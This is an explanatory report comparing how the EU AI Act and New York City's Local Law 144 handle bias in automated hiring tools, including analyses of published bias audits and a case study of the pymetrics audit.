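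*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, defines the CE mark as a marking by which the provider (the Act's word for the vendor) "indicates" that the system conforms. People who know the mark from toys and phone chargers often mistake it for official approval. An applicant who scored 58 would learn from it only that the vendor considers its own product lawful. When a notified body has carried out the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so a buyer who sees no number should assume that no outside body was involved.

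A self-declaration still has legal consequences. A vendor that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Regulators can demand the technical file, and equality bodies can obtain documents through regulators. The public database must also include the declaration and the instructions for use, which should report the tool's performance for particular groups where appropriate. An applicant could look these up and learn more than they would from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

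### Where a notified body comes in

Under Article 43 of the Act (European Commission online edition), vendors assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including employment, credit and public benefits. The eighth area is biometrics, which covers remote identification of people, sorting people into categories by their physical features, and emotion recognition. A biometrics vendor may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body to assess the system.

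While the standards are delayed, a vendor of facial recognition needs an outside assessment because it has no standard to follow, but a vendor of hiring software still assesses itself without one. AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the product's own assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body.

A notified body has more power than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines both the vendor's quality management system and the technical file of the particular AI system, then monitors the quality system. It can inspect the training and test data, run its own tests if the vendor's are unsatisfactory and, as a last resort, get access to the trained model. The vendor must also tell it about planned changes that could affect compliance.

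The resulting certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products, according to *Article 44* in the copy of the Act hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The vendor can apply for an extension. If a system stops meeting the requirements and the vendor doesn't fix the problem, the notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 44*. The CV tool never gets such a certificate. Its vendor must keep the declaration up to date, but the declaration doesn't expire and no outside body can withdraw it.

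Legislators limited outside assessment partly because certifiers had little experience with this kind of risk. That was a reasonable worry in 2024, and the Act lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas later. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. How well self-assessment has worked will be hard to judge if nobody outside the companies checks a sample of their assessments.

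It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the Act. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the August 2025 deadline, most states were behind schedule in naming their authorities, including those that designate notified bodies. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports similar delays for the bodies that assess medical devices. The 2026 amendment temporarily lets bodies already designated under certain product laws assess AI in those products if they meet some of the Act's requirements. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act itself.

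The amendment also lists the kinds of AI system for which a body can seek designation, with codes for regulated products and biometrics but none for hiring, lending or welfare. A firm that called itself a "notified body under the AI Act" when offering to certify a CV tool would be claiming a status that doesn't exist for such tools. The vendor may still hire a private auditor, but the auditor's report would not replace the vendor's own assessment.

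### A duty to look for bias, without a number

The data rules in the European Commission's *Article 10* are stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 because vendors can't opt out of them. A vendor must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be sufficiently representative and take account of the setting where employers will use the tool. A vendor that trained its score on applicants in Germany might need more data before selling it in Portugal.

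The article does not name a fairness measure or set a limit on the difference between groups. If women pass at 78% of the rate of men, the vendor must decide for itself whether the gap points to unlawful discrimination. EU equality law has no four-fifths rule. Under that law, a practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, which courts decide case by case.

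There are good reasons not to set a single ratio in a law that covers hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, because the four-fifths rule can mislead even in hiring. It is less clear why the Act doesn't require every vendor to choose a measure and publish the result. Two vendors with identical tools could currently pick different measures, reach opposite conclusions about bias and both sign the declaration.

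Testing for some kinds of bias also requires sensitive data. To compare pass rates by ethnicity, the vendor has to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law generally forbids it to process. The ban doesn't cover sex or age, so it doesn't prevent vendors from comparing women and men. The original Act made an exception to the ban for vendors of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved the exception to a new Article 4a and widened it to deployers and to other AI systems. An employer can therefore use the exception to test the tool on its own applicants at its own cutoff, although the article doesn't oblige employers to test. Vendors can already rely on it while they prepare for 2027.

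The vendor may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must secure the sensitive data, restrict access, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It may not transmit them to other parties or give other parties access.

That last condition could hinder independent audits. Read literally, it stops a vendor from giving applicants' ethnicity data to an outside bias auditor. The vendor could argue that an auditor who handles the data on its instructions is not another party, but an auditor who works on the client's instructions looks less independent. A vendor that retrains every month also needs to repeat the test, and the deletion rule may force it to collect the data again.

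Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the consumer organisation BEUC objected to extending the exception to all AI systems, and that the EU's data protection authorities wanted strict limits on it. The final text permits the processing only where "strictly necessary". This rule is probably about right, since nobody can find a gap between ethnic groups without knowing, or at least estimating, who belongs to each.

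### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to settle what words like "appropriate" mean in practice. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a vendor that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

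Two of the drafts matter most for the CV tool. prEN 18286 covers the quality management system that the Act requires, and JTC 21 released it for public comment in October 2025. prEN 18283 covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft, and a draft gives no presumption of conformity. The *Data and data governance guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists work on bias and data set quality among the standards still under development. The guideline predates the July 2026 amendment, but the amendment cites the late standards as a reason for delay.

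A presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. If the Commission cited the quality management standard alone, a vendor that followed it would be presumed compliant in its procedures but not in its data. The bias standard could do more for applicants, but if it lets each vendor choose any measure and any limit, a regulator will find it hard to object to a tool with an impact ratio of 0.6 and complete paperwork.

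ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, even though European standards bodies have adopted it. The Act requires a quality system that keeps a particular product in line with the law, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 works from the company's own risk criteria. Much of the record-keeping overlaps, so a certified vendor has a head start, but its certificate does not prove compliance with the Act.

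### A tool that the vendor retrains every month

A vendor must reassess its system after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after sale that the vendor did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the vendor assessed the system. Under Recital 128, the modified system counts as a new AI system. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43 exempts changes that the vendor determined in advance and described in its technical file. US regulators use a similar idea for medical software, but they require vendors to get the plan for changes approved first.

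The exemption may not cover a model that engineers retrain each month and release by hand, because the recital describes continued learning as automatic adaptation. The vendor can probably rely instead on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes the vendor planned in its initial assessment.

Much therefore depends on how the vendor writes its plan. Suppose the vendor commits to retrain on the previous 12 months of applications, test each version on a fresh sample, and release it only if the impact ratio for women is at least 0.75. A version that scores 0.77 is a planned change, but one that scores 0.70 is outside the plan, and the vendor must hold it back or consider a new assessment. Another vendor might write only that it retrains monthly on recent data, and then argue that it had planned for any result.

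CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) rejects such a broad reading, arguing that planned changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and the paper's series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The paper acknowledges, however, that vendors can choose strategically how broadly to define that first assessment. A hiring vendor approves its own plan, so its tool can go on sale without anyone outside the company checking whether the plan is too vague.

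A plan that sets a numeric limit can still fail if the vendor tests too few people. Suppose a tool passes 50% of men and has a true impact ratio of 0.78. If the vendor tests each version on 100 men and 100 women, the measured ratio will fall below 0.75 by chance alone in about four tests out of ten. With 10,000 of each, this will happen in fewer than one test in a hundred.

The plan also needs a fixed point of comparison. If each version's ratio may be up to 0.02 lower than the previous version's, a tool that starts at 0.90 could fall to 0.66 after 12 releases without breaching the plan. The legal definition refers to the initial assessment, so the vendor should compare every version with the one it assessed then.

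In CERRE's main example of changes to a CV-screening tool, a retailer starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds analysis of candidates' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification because the purpose, data and functions all change. It finds more ordinary changes ambiguous, such as using the tool for all job roles instead of only entry-level ones, or lowering the cutoff through the vendor's own settings. It also reaches no firm answer on whether replacing the underlying language model counts, even if accuracy changes significantly, because that again depends on what the first assessment anticipated. Since the impact ratio depends on the cutoff, a careful vendor would test the whole range of cutoffs that its settings allow.

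An employer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified tool and has to carry out the conformity assessment itself. Under the 2026 amendment, the original vendor must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. A company that builds a CV filter on top of a general-purpose chatbot can also become a provider. CERRE thinks it is less clear whether an employer becomes one when staff only use a chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers.

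Systems that depend on one another create another gap. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a risk score for surgery patients to set the sensitivity of alarms on the ward. When the vendor recalibrates the score as planned, the alarms can get worse even though nobody has changed them. This can happen without a substantial modification to either system.

For the CV tool, this question decides only whether the vendor has to repeat its own assessment. Even then, CERRE points out, the vendor need not repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect, under the EU's general guidance on product rules. For a biometric system that needs a notified body, the same question decides whether an outsider examines the new version. CERRE wants the Commission's forthcoming guidelines to include criteria, examples of changes that do and do not require a new assessment and, where feasible, numerical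 thresholds. One of its proposed criteria is a significant change in bias, which would help with the CV tool more than anything now in the definition.

Retraining can also reinforce the tool's own mistakes. Suppose the vendor trains each version on how well recent hires did their jobs. In the earlier example, the tool rejected 120 of the 300 capable applicants in group B. They were never hired, so the next version can't learn from how they would have performed. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, also uses a hiring assistant to illustrate this problem. For systems that continue to learn, the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 15 includes a duty to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will shape later inputs. Article 10 requires any vendor of a trained high-risk system to look for such feedback loops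 when it examines its data. As one remedy, employers could interview a small random sample of the people the tool would reject.

A change in who applies for a job is not a change to the hiring tool, so it can't be a substantial modification, however badly the results shift. The Act instead relies on post-market monitoring, which requires the vendor to collect and review information about how the tool performs in use, following a plan in its technical file. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* includes the Act's explanation that monitoring helps vendors deal with risks from systems that keep learning. Vendors must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the tool could qualify.

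The vendor will discover such discrimination only if someone compares the groups, and employers usually hold the necessary figures. A sensible vendor's sales contracts would require employers to share them. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans. The original Act would have made a template compulsory.

### Why the EU delayed the rules

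The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start date depend on when standards and other support became available, with final deadlines that would apply regardless. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the CV tool, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat the change as a general pause, since the duties on general-purpose models and most transparency rules kept their dates.

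The European Union justified the delay by pointing to late standards, missing national authorities and higher compliance costs than expected. Small companies had the strongest case for it. Without a standard, a vendor with ten employees must pay lawyers to interpret "appropriate measures", and may have to redo the work when the standard arrives. The telecoms industry wanted to wait until a year after the standards were ready, while CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, asked for the fixed dates that became law.

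Campaign groups and individual citizens opposed the postponement during the Commission's consultation, and BEUC objected later. As Niestadt recounts, the Commission carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. It estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but lawmakers had no comparable official figure for the harm to people whom a biased tool might reject in the meantime.

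The shortage of notified bodies is a good reason to delay the rules for biometric systems, which can't go on sale without one's assessment, but not the rules for hiring tools. A hiring vendor can compare pass rates and look for gaps in its training data without a standard. The EU could have brought those duties in on time and postponed the rest. With fixed dates, companies at least know when to be ready, but the same problem will return in December 2027 if the standards are still unfinished.

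The delay also lets more products escape the rules. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, a single earlier sale exempts every later unit of the same type and model, as long as the design doesn't change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, but private employers' tools have no such deadline.

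Monthly retraining makes this exemption hard to apply. Under the original Act's preamble, a "significant change" in design means the same in substance as a substantial modification. Whether a change counts as one depends on what the vendor planned in its initial conformity assessment. A tool from before December 2027 may never have had that assessment, so there would be no plan to judge the next version against. An employer shopping for CV software in 2028 could find two similar products, one with a CE mark and a file on bias, and the other lawfully without either.

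## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City prescribes how bias in hiring tools is measured and requires an outside auditor, whereas the EU lets vendors choose their own measure and assess their own products. Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), employers and employment agencies may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Wright, Muenster and colleagues call it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms in *Null Compliance* (2024).

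The law requires only the calculation and publication of impact ratios, and the notices. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. When enforcement began in July 2023, some news outlets wrongly reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software free of racial and gender bias.

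### Which tools need an audit, and who may do it

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its rule, set out in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output" such as a score, a label or a ranking. The rule doesn't cover software that only transcribes an interview.

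The output must also carry enough weight in the decision, which means that the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. The warehouse employer that rejects everyone below 60 relies on the score alone, so it needs an audit. If a second employer buys the same software but gives the score a weight of 30%, with 35% each for work history and an interview, it needs no audit, although the score could still decide who gets the job. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this test, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that judgement.

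The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, must not work for the employer or vendor during the audit, and must not have a significant financial interest in either. The rule's definition of an independent auditor doesn't mention accreditation or training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the auditor also decides how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. In the department's example, the vendor hands over records of past applicants and the auditor calculates ratios from them, so an auditor can comply without running the software.

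The employer posts the summary on the careers section of its website. The summary must state the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's number of applicants, pass rate and impact ratio, and the date the employer began using the tool. The applicant numbers are especially useful because they let a reader test whether a low ratio might be due to chance. But the employer does not have to send the city a copy, and the city keeps no public register.

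Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. A line on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note, overstates this rule by describing a right to "opt out".

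The city code (American Legal Publishing online edition, 2021) sets penalties of $500 to $1,500 for each violation after the first. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, as is each failure to notify a candidate. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the top rate. They also found it unclear whether violations accrue per system, per job posting or per applicant. If they accrue per applicant, 2,000 missed notices would cost about $1 million even at the lowest rate.

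### Selection tools and scoring tools

If a tool passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. In the department's invented example of a CV screener, the impact ratio is 0.98 for women overall but 0.79 for Native American women. The lower figure is based on 17 applicants, seven of whom passed, and one more pass would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still include the group's numbers and the reason for the omission.

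If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The impact ratio compares these shares, which the rule calls scoring rates. In the department's second example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the Asian women's impact ratio is 0.33. The department presents this as a model of a valid audit and does not comment on the ratio.

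Few employers set their cutoff at the median. If equal numbers of men and women apply and the warehouse scores follow the bell curves described earlier, about 56% of the men and 44% of the women will score above the median, and the published ratio will be 0.80. An employer that uses the strict cutoff described earlier has a true ratio of 0.59 but may still publish the 0.80. If the software returned only "pass" or "fail" at that cutoff, the auditor would have to report the 0.59. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring the gap across the whole range of scores, which would reveal this difference.

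Neither calculation covers age or disability. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could still produce perfect ratios for sex and race. Nearly every published audit that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed covered only the groups on the city's list.

### The 116 published audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. A report can cover several tools or jobs, and these contained 116 audits by 11 auditors. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an advocacy group, but the team published its data and code for anyone to check.

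In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the federal four-fifths rule. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. In 41% of the low ratios, a non-white group passed at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The others followed no clear pattern.

The 53% can be consistent with the 13 reports that Wright and colleagues collected earlier, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, because a single audit can contain up to 23 ratios, many of them for very small groups. If an audit has 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of being low, at least one will be low 56% of the time. The 53% is therefore weak evidence that half the tools discriminate. Judging a particular tool requires checking the size of the group behind each low ratio.

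Some auditors also calculated ratios against the wrong group. More than half the audits included a ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the rule requires comparing each group with the one selected at the highest rate. Using a group with a lower selection rate for comparison can make a tool look better. If a tool selects 60% of the top group and 45% of another, the correct ratio is 0.75, but an auditor who compares the second group with one selected at 50% will report 0.90.

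Most reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. An employer may rely on records pooled from several employers if it contributed its own or has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum for that contribution. Suppose other employers supply records of 9,900 men and 9,900 women, of whom 50% and 47% pass, a ratio of 0.94. The warehouse employer adds 100 men and 100 women, and passes ten of the men and six of the women. Its own ratio is 0.60, but the pooled ratio is still 0.94. Pooling records from different jobs can also hide differences. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website.

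They also found identical results in reports posted by different employers, including JetBlue, Pfizer and the retailer Burlington, which all used tools from the vendor HireVue. DCI Consulting Group produced every report with such duplicates. Pooled data could explain them, and pooling is legal, but a JetBlue applicant could not have known that the figures might describe Pfizer applicants.

An employer with too few records of real use for a statistically significant audit may use other data, called test data. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some of these audits, the applicants' scores came from a Python function that generates random numbers. Random scores put roughly half of every group above the median, so the ratios will be close to 1 however the tool treats real people. In another audit, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Results like these contain no information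 about bias, and the department should reject them.

Yearly audits should show whether a tool has become more or less fair, but the researchers could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some follow-ups appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 report, while others used newer data or a mixture. Cen and Alur note that the law lets an auditor exclude certain time periods if the report discloses this.

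Many reports also lacked a version number for the tool, which the rule doesn't require. If a ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.88 between two reports, the vendor may have improved the model, different people may have applied, or the auditor may have used data from different months. Without the version and comparable data, a reader can't tell which. The rule does require the date the employer first used the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find this date in 86% of the audits.

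### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Applicants don't always disclose their sex or race. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several it was missing for far more people than had supplied it. The rule requires the auditor to leave these people out of the ratios and state how many were left out.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far a ratio could move if the missing people were included. Let a group have n known applicants, of whom s passed, and let x be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all x belonged to this group and failed, its selection rate would be at its lowest. If they all belonged to it and passed, the rate would be at its highest:

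s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Dividing both ends by the top group's selection rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose 45 of a group's 100 known applicants pass and the top group's pass rate is 0.50. The reported ratio is 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. If there are also 50 applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true pass rate could be as low as 45/150, or 0.30, if all 50 belong to it and fail, and as high as 95/150, or 0.63, if all 50 belong to it and pass. If the top group's rate stays at 0.50, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60, a serious disadvantage, to 1.27, a clear advantage.

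By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case that assumes all the missing applicants belong to one group and get the same result, which is unlikely. When the researchers made the milder assumption that the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. They considered this assumption unlikely to hold, because people who withhold their race or sex may differ from those who disclose it. Both calculations keep the other groups' rates fixed, so neither covers every possibility.

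In the example, suppose the group makes up a fifth of the known applicants. Under the milder assumption, ten of the 50 unknown applicants belong to it, and the ratio must lie between 0.82 and 1.00.

An auditor could narrow the range without learning anyone's race, because the employer already knows who passed. Suppose 20 of the 50 unknown applicants passed and 30 failed. In the worst case, all 30 failures and none of the passes belong to the group, so its rate is 45/130 and the ratio is 0.69. In the best case, all 20 passes and none of the failures belong to the group, so its rate is 65/120 and the ratio is 1.08.

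| What the reader knows about the 50 applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 20 passed and 30 failed | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| Ten belong to the group | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish pass rates for people whose demographic group is unknown, along with the range of possible impact ratios. The pass rates would take almost no work to add, and the city has little reason not to require them, since it already requires audits to report the number of people whose group is unknown.

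Some companies claimed much more than their data supported. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group or the number whose demographic data were missing. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

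### Employers that publish nothing

Most employers in the city have posted no audit. Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for audits and notices as job seekers would. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice.

An employer that appeared to post nothing was not necessarily breaking the law, so Wright and colleagues rejected the conclusion that about 95% of employers were violating it. Such an employer may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't carry enough weight in hiring decisions for the law to apply. It may have sent its notices by email, which is legal, or put its report on a page the students didn't find. It may also be violating the law because it has never heard of it, is still looking for an auditor, or has done an audit and kept the results private. These cases look the same from outside.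 The researchers call this "null compliance", a state in which the public can't tell whether an employer that shows no evidence of complying is obliged to comply.

The published audits are therefore probably not typical. An employer that sees a bad result in a draft has good reason to withhold it, since a discrimination claim could cost far more than the city's fines. The employer could also avoid the law by changing its process so that the score no longer outweighs the interview. Wright and colleagues suggest that this freedom may help explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8. Unpublished audits may contain lower ratios, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they do.

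*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) describes the same problem from the auditors' side. Two research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society, interviewed at least 15 auditors and other experts. The auditors routinely named access to data as their greatest obstacle. An early draft of the law made vendors responsible for the audits, but the final version made employers responsible, and they typically lease the software and can't inspect how it works. An employer's auditor therefore depends on a vendor that the law doesn't require to cooperate.

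Auditors also lacked a clear standard for their role. One interviewee, whose firm prepares companies for audits, blamed lobbying by large employment companies for narrowing the law's scope. The firm would gain business from a broader law, but the complaint is consistent with the rule's history, since the department revised its definition of a covered tool after employers and vendors commented. Groves concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a system of outside audits that made hiring fairer. There is strong evidence that the law failed to create such a system, but there are no comparable figures from before the law to show whether hiring became fairer.

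### Enforcement

The department's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department relied mainly on complaints, had received few, and took what Mayuga called an "education-first approach".

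In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department received few complaints, partly because many never reached it. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls, according to DLA Piper. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

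The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits, so stricter enforcement could help or hurt its business. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) also reports that the department had made little use of technical help available from the city's technology office.

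The choice of companies is a bigger problem than the missed violations. All 32 came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell University and by the ACLU, so the department checked only employers that had at least tried to comply. Wright and colleagues believed that the department had no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller found that the law does give it that power, but that the department rarely used it.

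In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, stronger reviews of audits and a check on whether employers renew them each year. It declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations on the Comptroller's list. Its statement about non-compliance is unconvincing, because few complaints and a sample of companies that had published audits can't show that violations are rare. The department also rejected the steps that would have produced better evidence.

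The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm WilmerHale describes him as an aggressive enforcer in its November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The department also has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

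It is unclear whether this has led to any penalties under Local Law 144. The proposed rules that WilmerHale lists cover hidden fees and AI chatbots, not hiring audits. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees but leaves the audit requirements unchanged.

### What the law made public

Before 2023, outsiders seldom saw selection rates for commercial hiring software, and federal enforcers would normally have needed a discrimination complaint to obtain them. The law put more than a hundred sets of results on public websites, with enough detail for outsiders to find wrong comparison groups, random scores and missing applicants. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives researchers no comparable data. The Comptroller's review also depended on public access, because its list of 32 companies came from people who had searched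 for the published audits.

The law also gave auditors a common calculation. Auditors told Groves that some companies had adopted wider safeguards because of the law, although auditors have an interest in saying so. One interviewee saw the law as a poor but necessary first attempt.

Several of the remaining faults would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file each audit with the city before using a tool, and that the city keep all the audits, including old ones, on one public page. Some employers had overwritten the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. If each audit gave a version number and the dates of its data in a standard format, readers could compare one year with the next. A filing requirement alone wouldn't solve null compliance, because an employer could still decide that its tool was out of scope. The city would also need to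 ask employers what software they use and how much weight they give it.

Other states have borrowed only part of the law. Cunningham and Witt trace Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which takes effect in October 2027, partly to New York's law, but the Connecticut bill requires notices instead of audits. Employers there will have a reason to test their tools, because courts may consider evidence of testing in discrimination cases. But the notice to applicants will cover the tool's purpose and the personal data it uses, not the rates at which it passes different groups.

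## pymetrics: a hiring tool that passed its audit

In 2020 computer scientists from Northeastern University audited pymetrics, a US start-up whose tool screens job applicants. The audit went much further than New York's law would later require. The auditors read the source code, tried to trick the software into producing a biased model, and concluded that pymetrics had passed. In 2026 other researchers published an analysis of four million applications to the company's clients. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten of the jobs with enough data to test. Both findings can be right, because the auditors examined how pymetrics tested its models before release, while the later researchers examined how real applicants fared.

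### Games instead of CVs

Applicants to a pymetrics client play 12 or 16 short online games, which have no winners or losers. The company based most of them on published psychology experiments. The software records how each person plays as a few dozen numbers, which pymetrics uses as signs of traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. pymetrics keeps the results and reuses them if the same person applies to another client within 330 days.

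To build a model, pymetrics asks the client to choose at least 50 employees who do the job well, who then play the same games. The company adds a comparison sample of earlier players from its database. A machine learning algorithm learns which patterns of play distinguish the employees from the comparison sample, so new applicants score highly if they play as the employees did. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues), which the auditors wrote with pymetrics staff, gives the usual cutoffs: the tool recommends applicants from the 50th percentile up and highly recommends those from the 70th. Employers are likely to reject the rest without a person looking at their applications.

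If a warehouse's best-rated packers are mostly young white men, the model may favour people who play like young white men, even though it never receives anyone's age, race or sex. pymetrics therefore tests each model for bias before releasing it.

The test uses a "bias set" of earlier players who answered an optional survey about their sex and race. The set typically contains more than 10,000 people, with equal shares from each group that the EEOC recognises. The model scores them all, and the software calculates impact ratios at the 50th and 70th percentiles. If a model passes 55% of the white people in the bias set and 42% of the Black people, for example, the ratio is 0.76 and pymetrics cannot release the model. The software then searches for another combination of game results that still predicts well, and might find one that passes 54% and 45%, a ratio of 0.83. If no combination works,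 pymetrics asks the client to reconsider which employees it chose.

The people in the bias set are not the people who will apply for the job. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) acknowledged that the applicant pool can strongly affect results and promised frequent checks after release. It also compared an AI audit to the safety test of a new car.

### What the Northeastern auditors checked

The auditors examined one claim, that pymetrics' process produces models that meet the four-fifths rule as the company interprets it. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes unusually good access. pymetrics gave the auditors internal manuals and eight "notebooks", the files of code in which its data scientists build models. One was a blank template, five came from a random selection of recent clients, and one came from a client that had asked for extensive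 changes to the bias test. The auditors spent most of their time on the eighth, which included all the data behind a finished model. They also watched a data scientist build and release a model, to confirm that the company worked this way.

pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and all the money arrived before the auditors delivered their findings. The company didn't know in advance which tests they would run. They could publish anything except its code, data and manuals, after giving it 30 days to fix any problems. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, posted the contract and budget online, along with a promise not to work for a competitor. Few buyers of an audited product ever see documents like these.

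The code calculated impact ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups, and the models used no demographic data in training. The auditors then posed as a dishonest client and tried to get a biased model through the test by supplying invented data about employees, such as data weighted towards white men. Each time, the software either found no acceptable model or produced one that passed.

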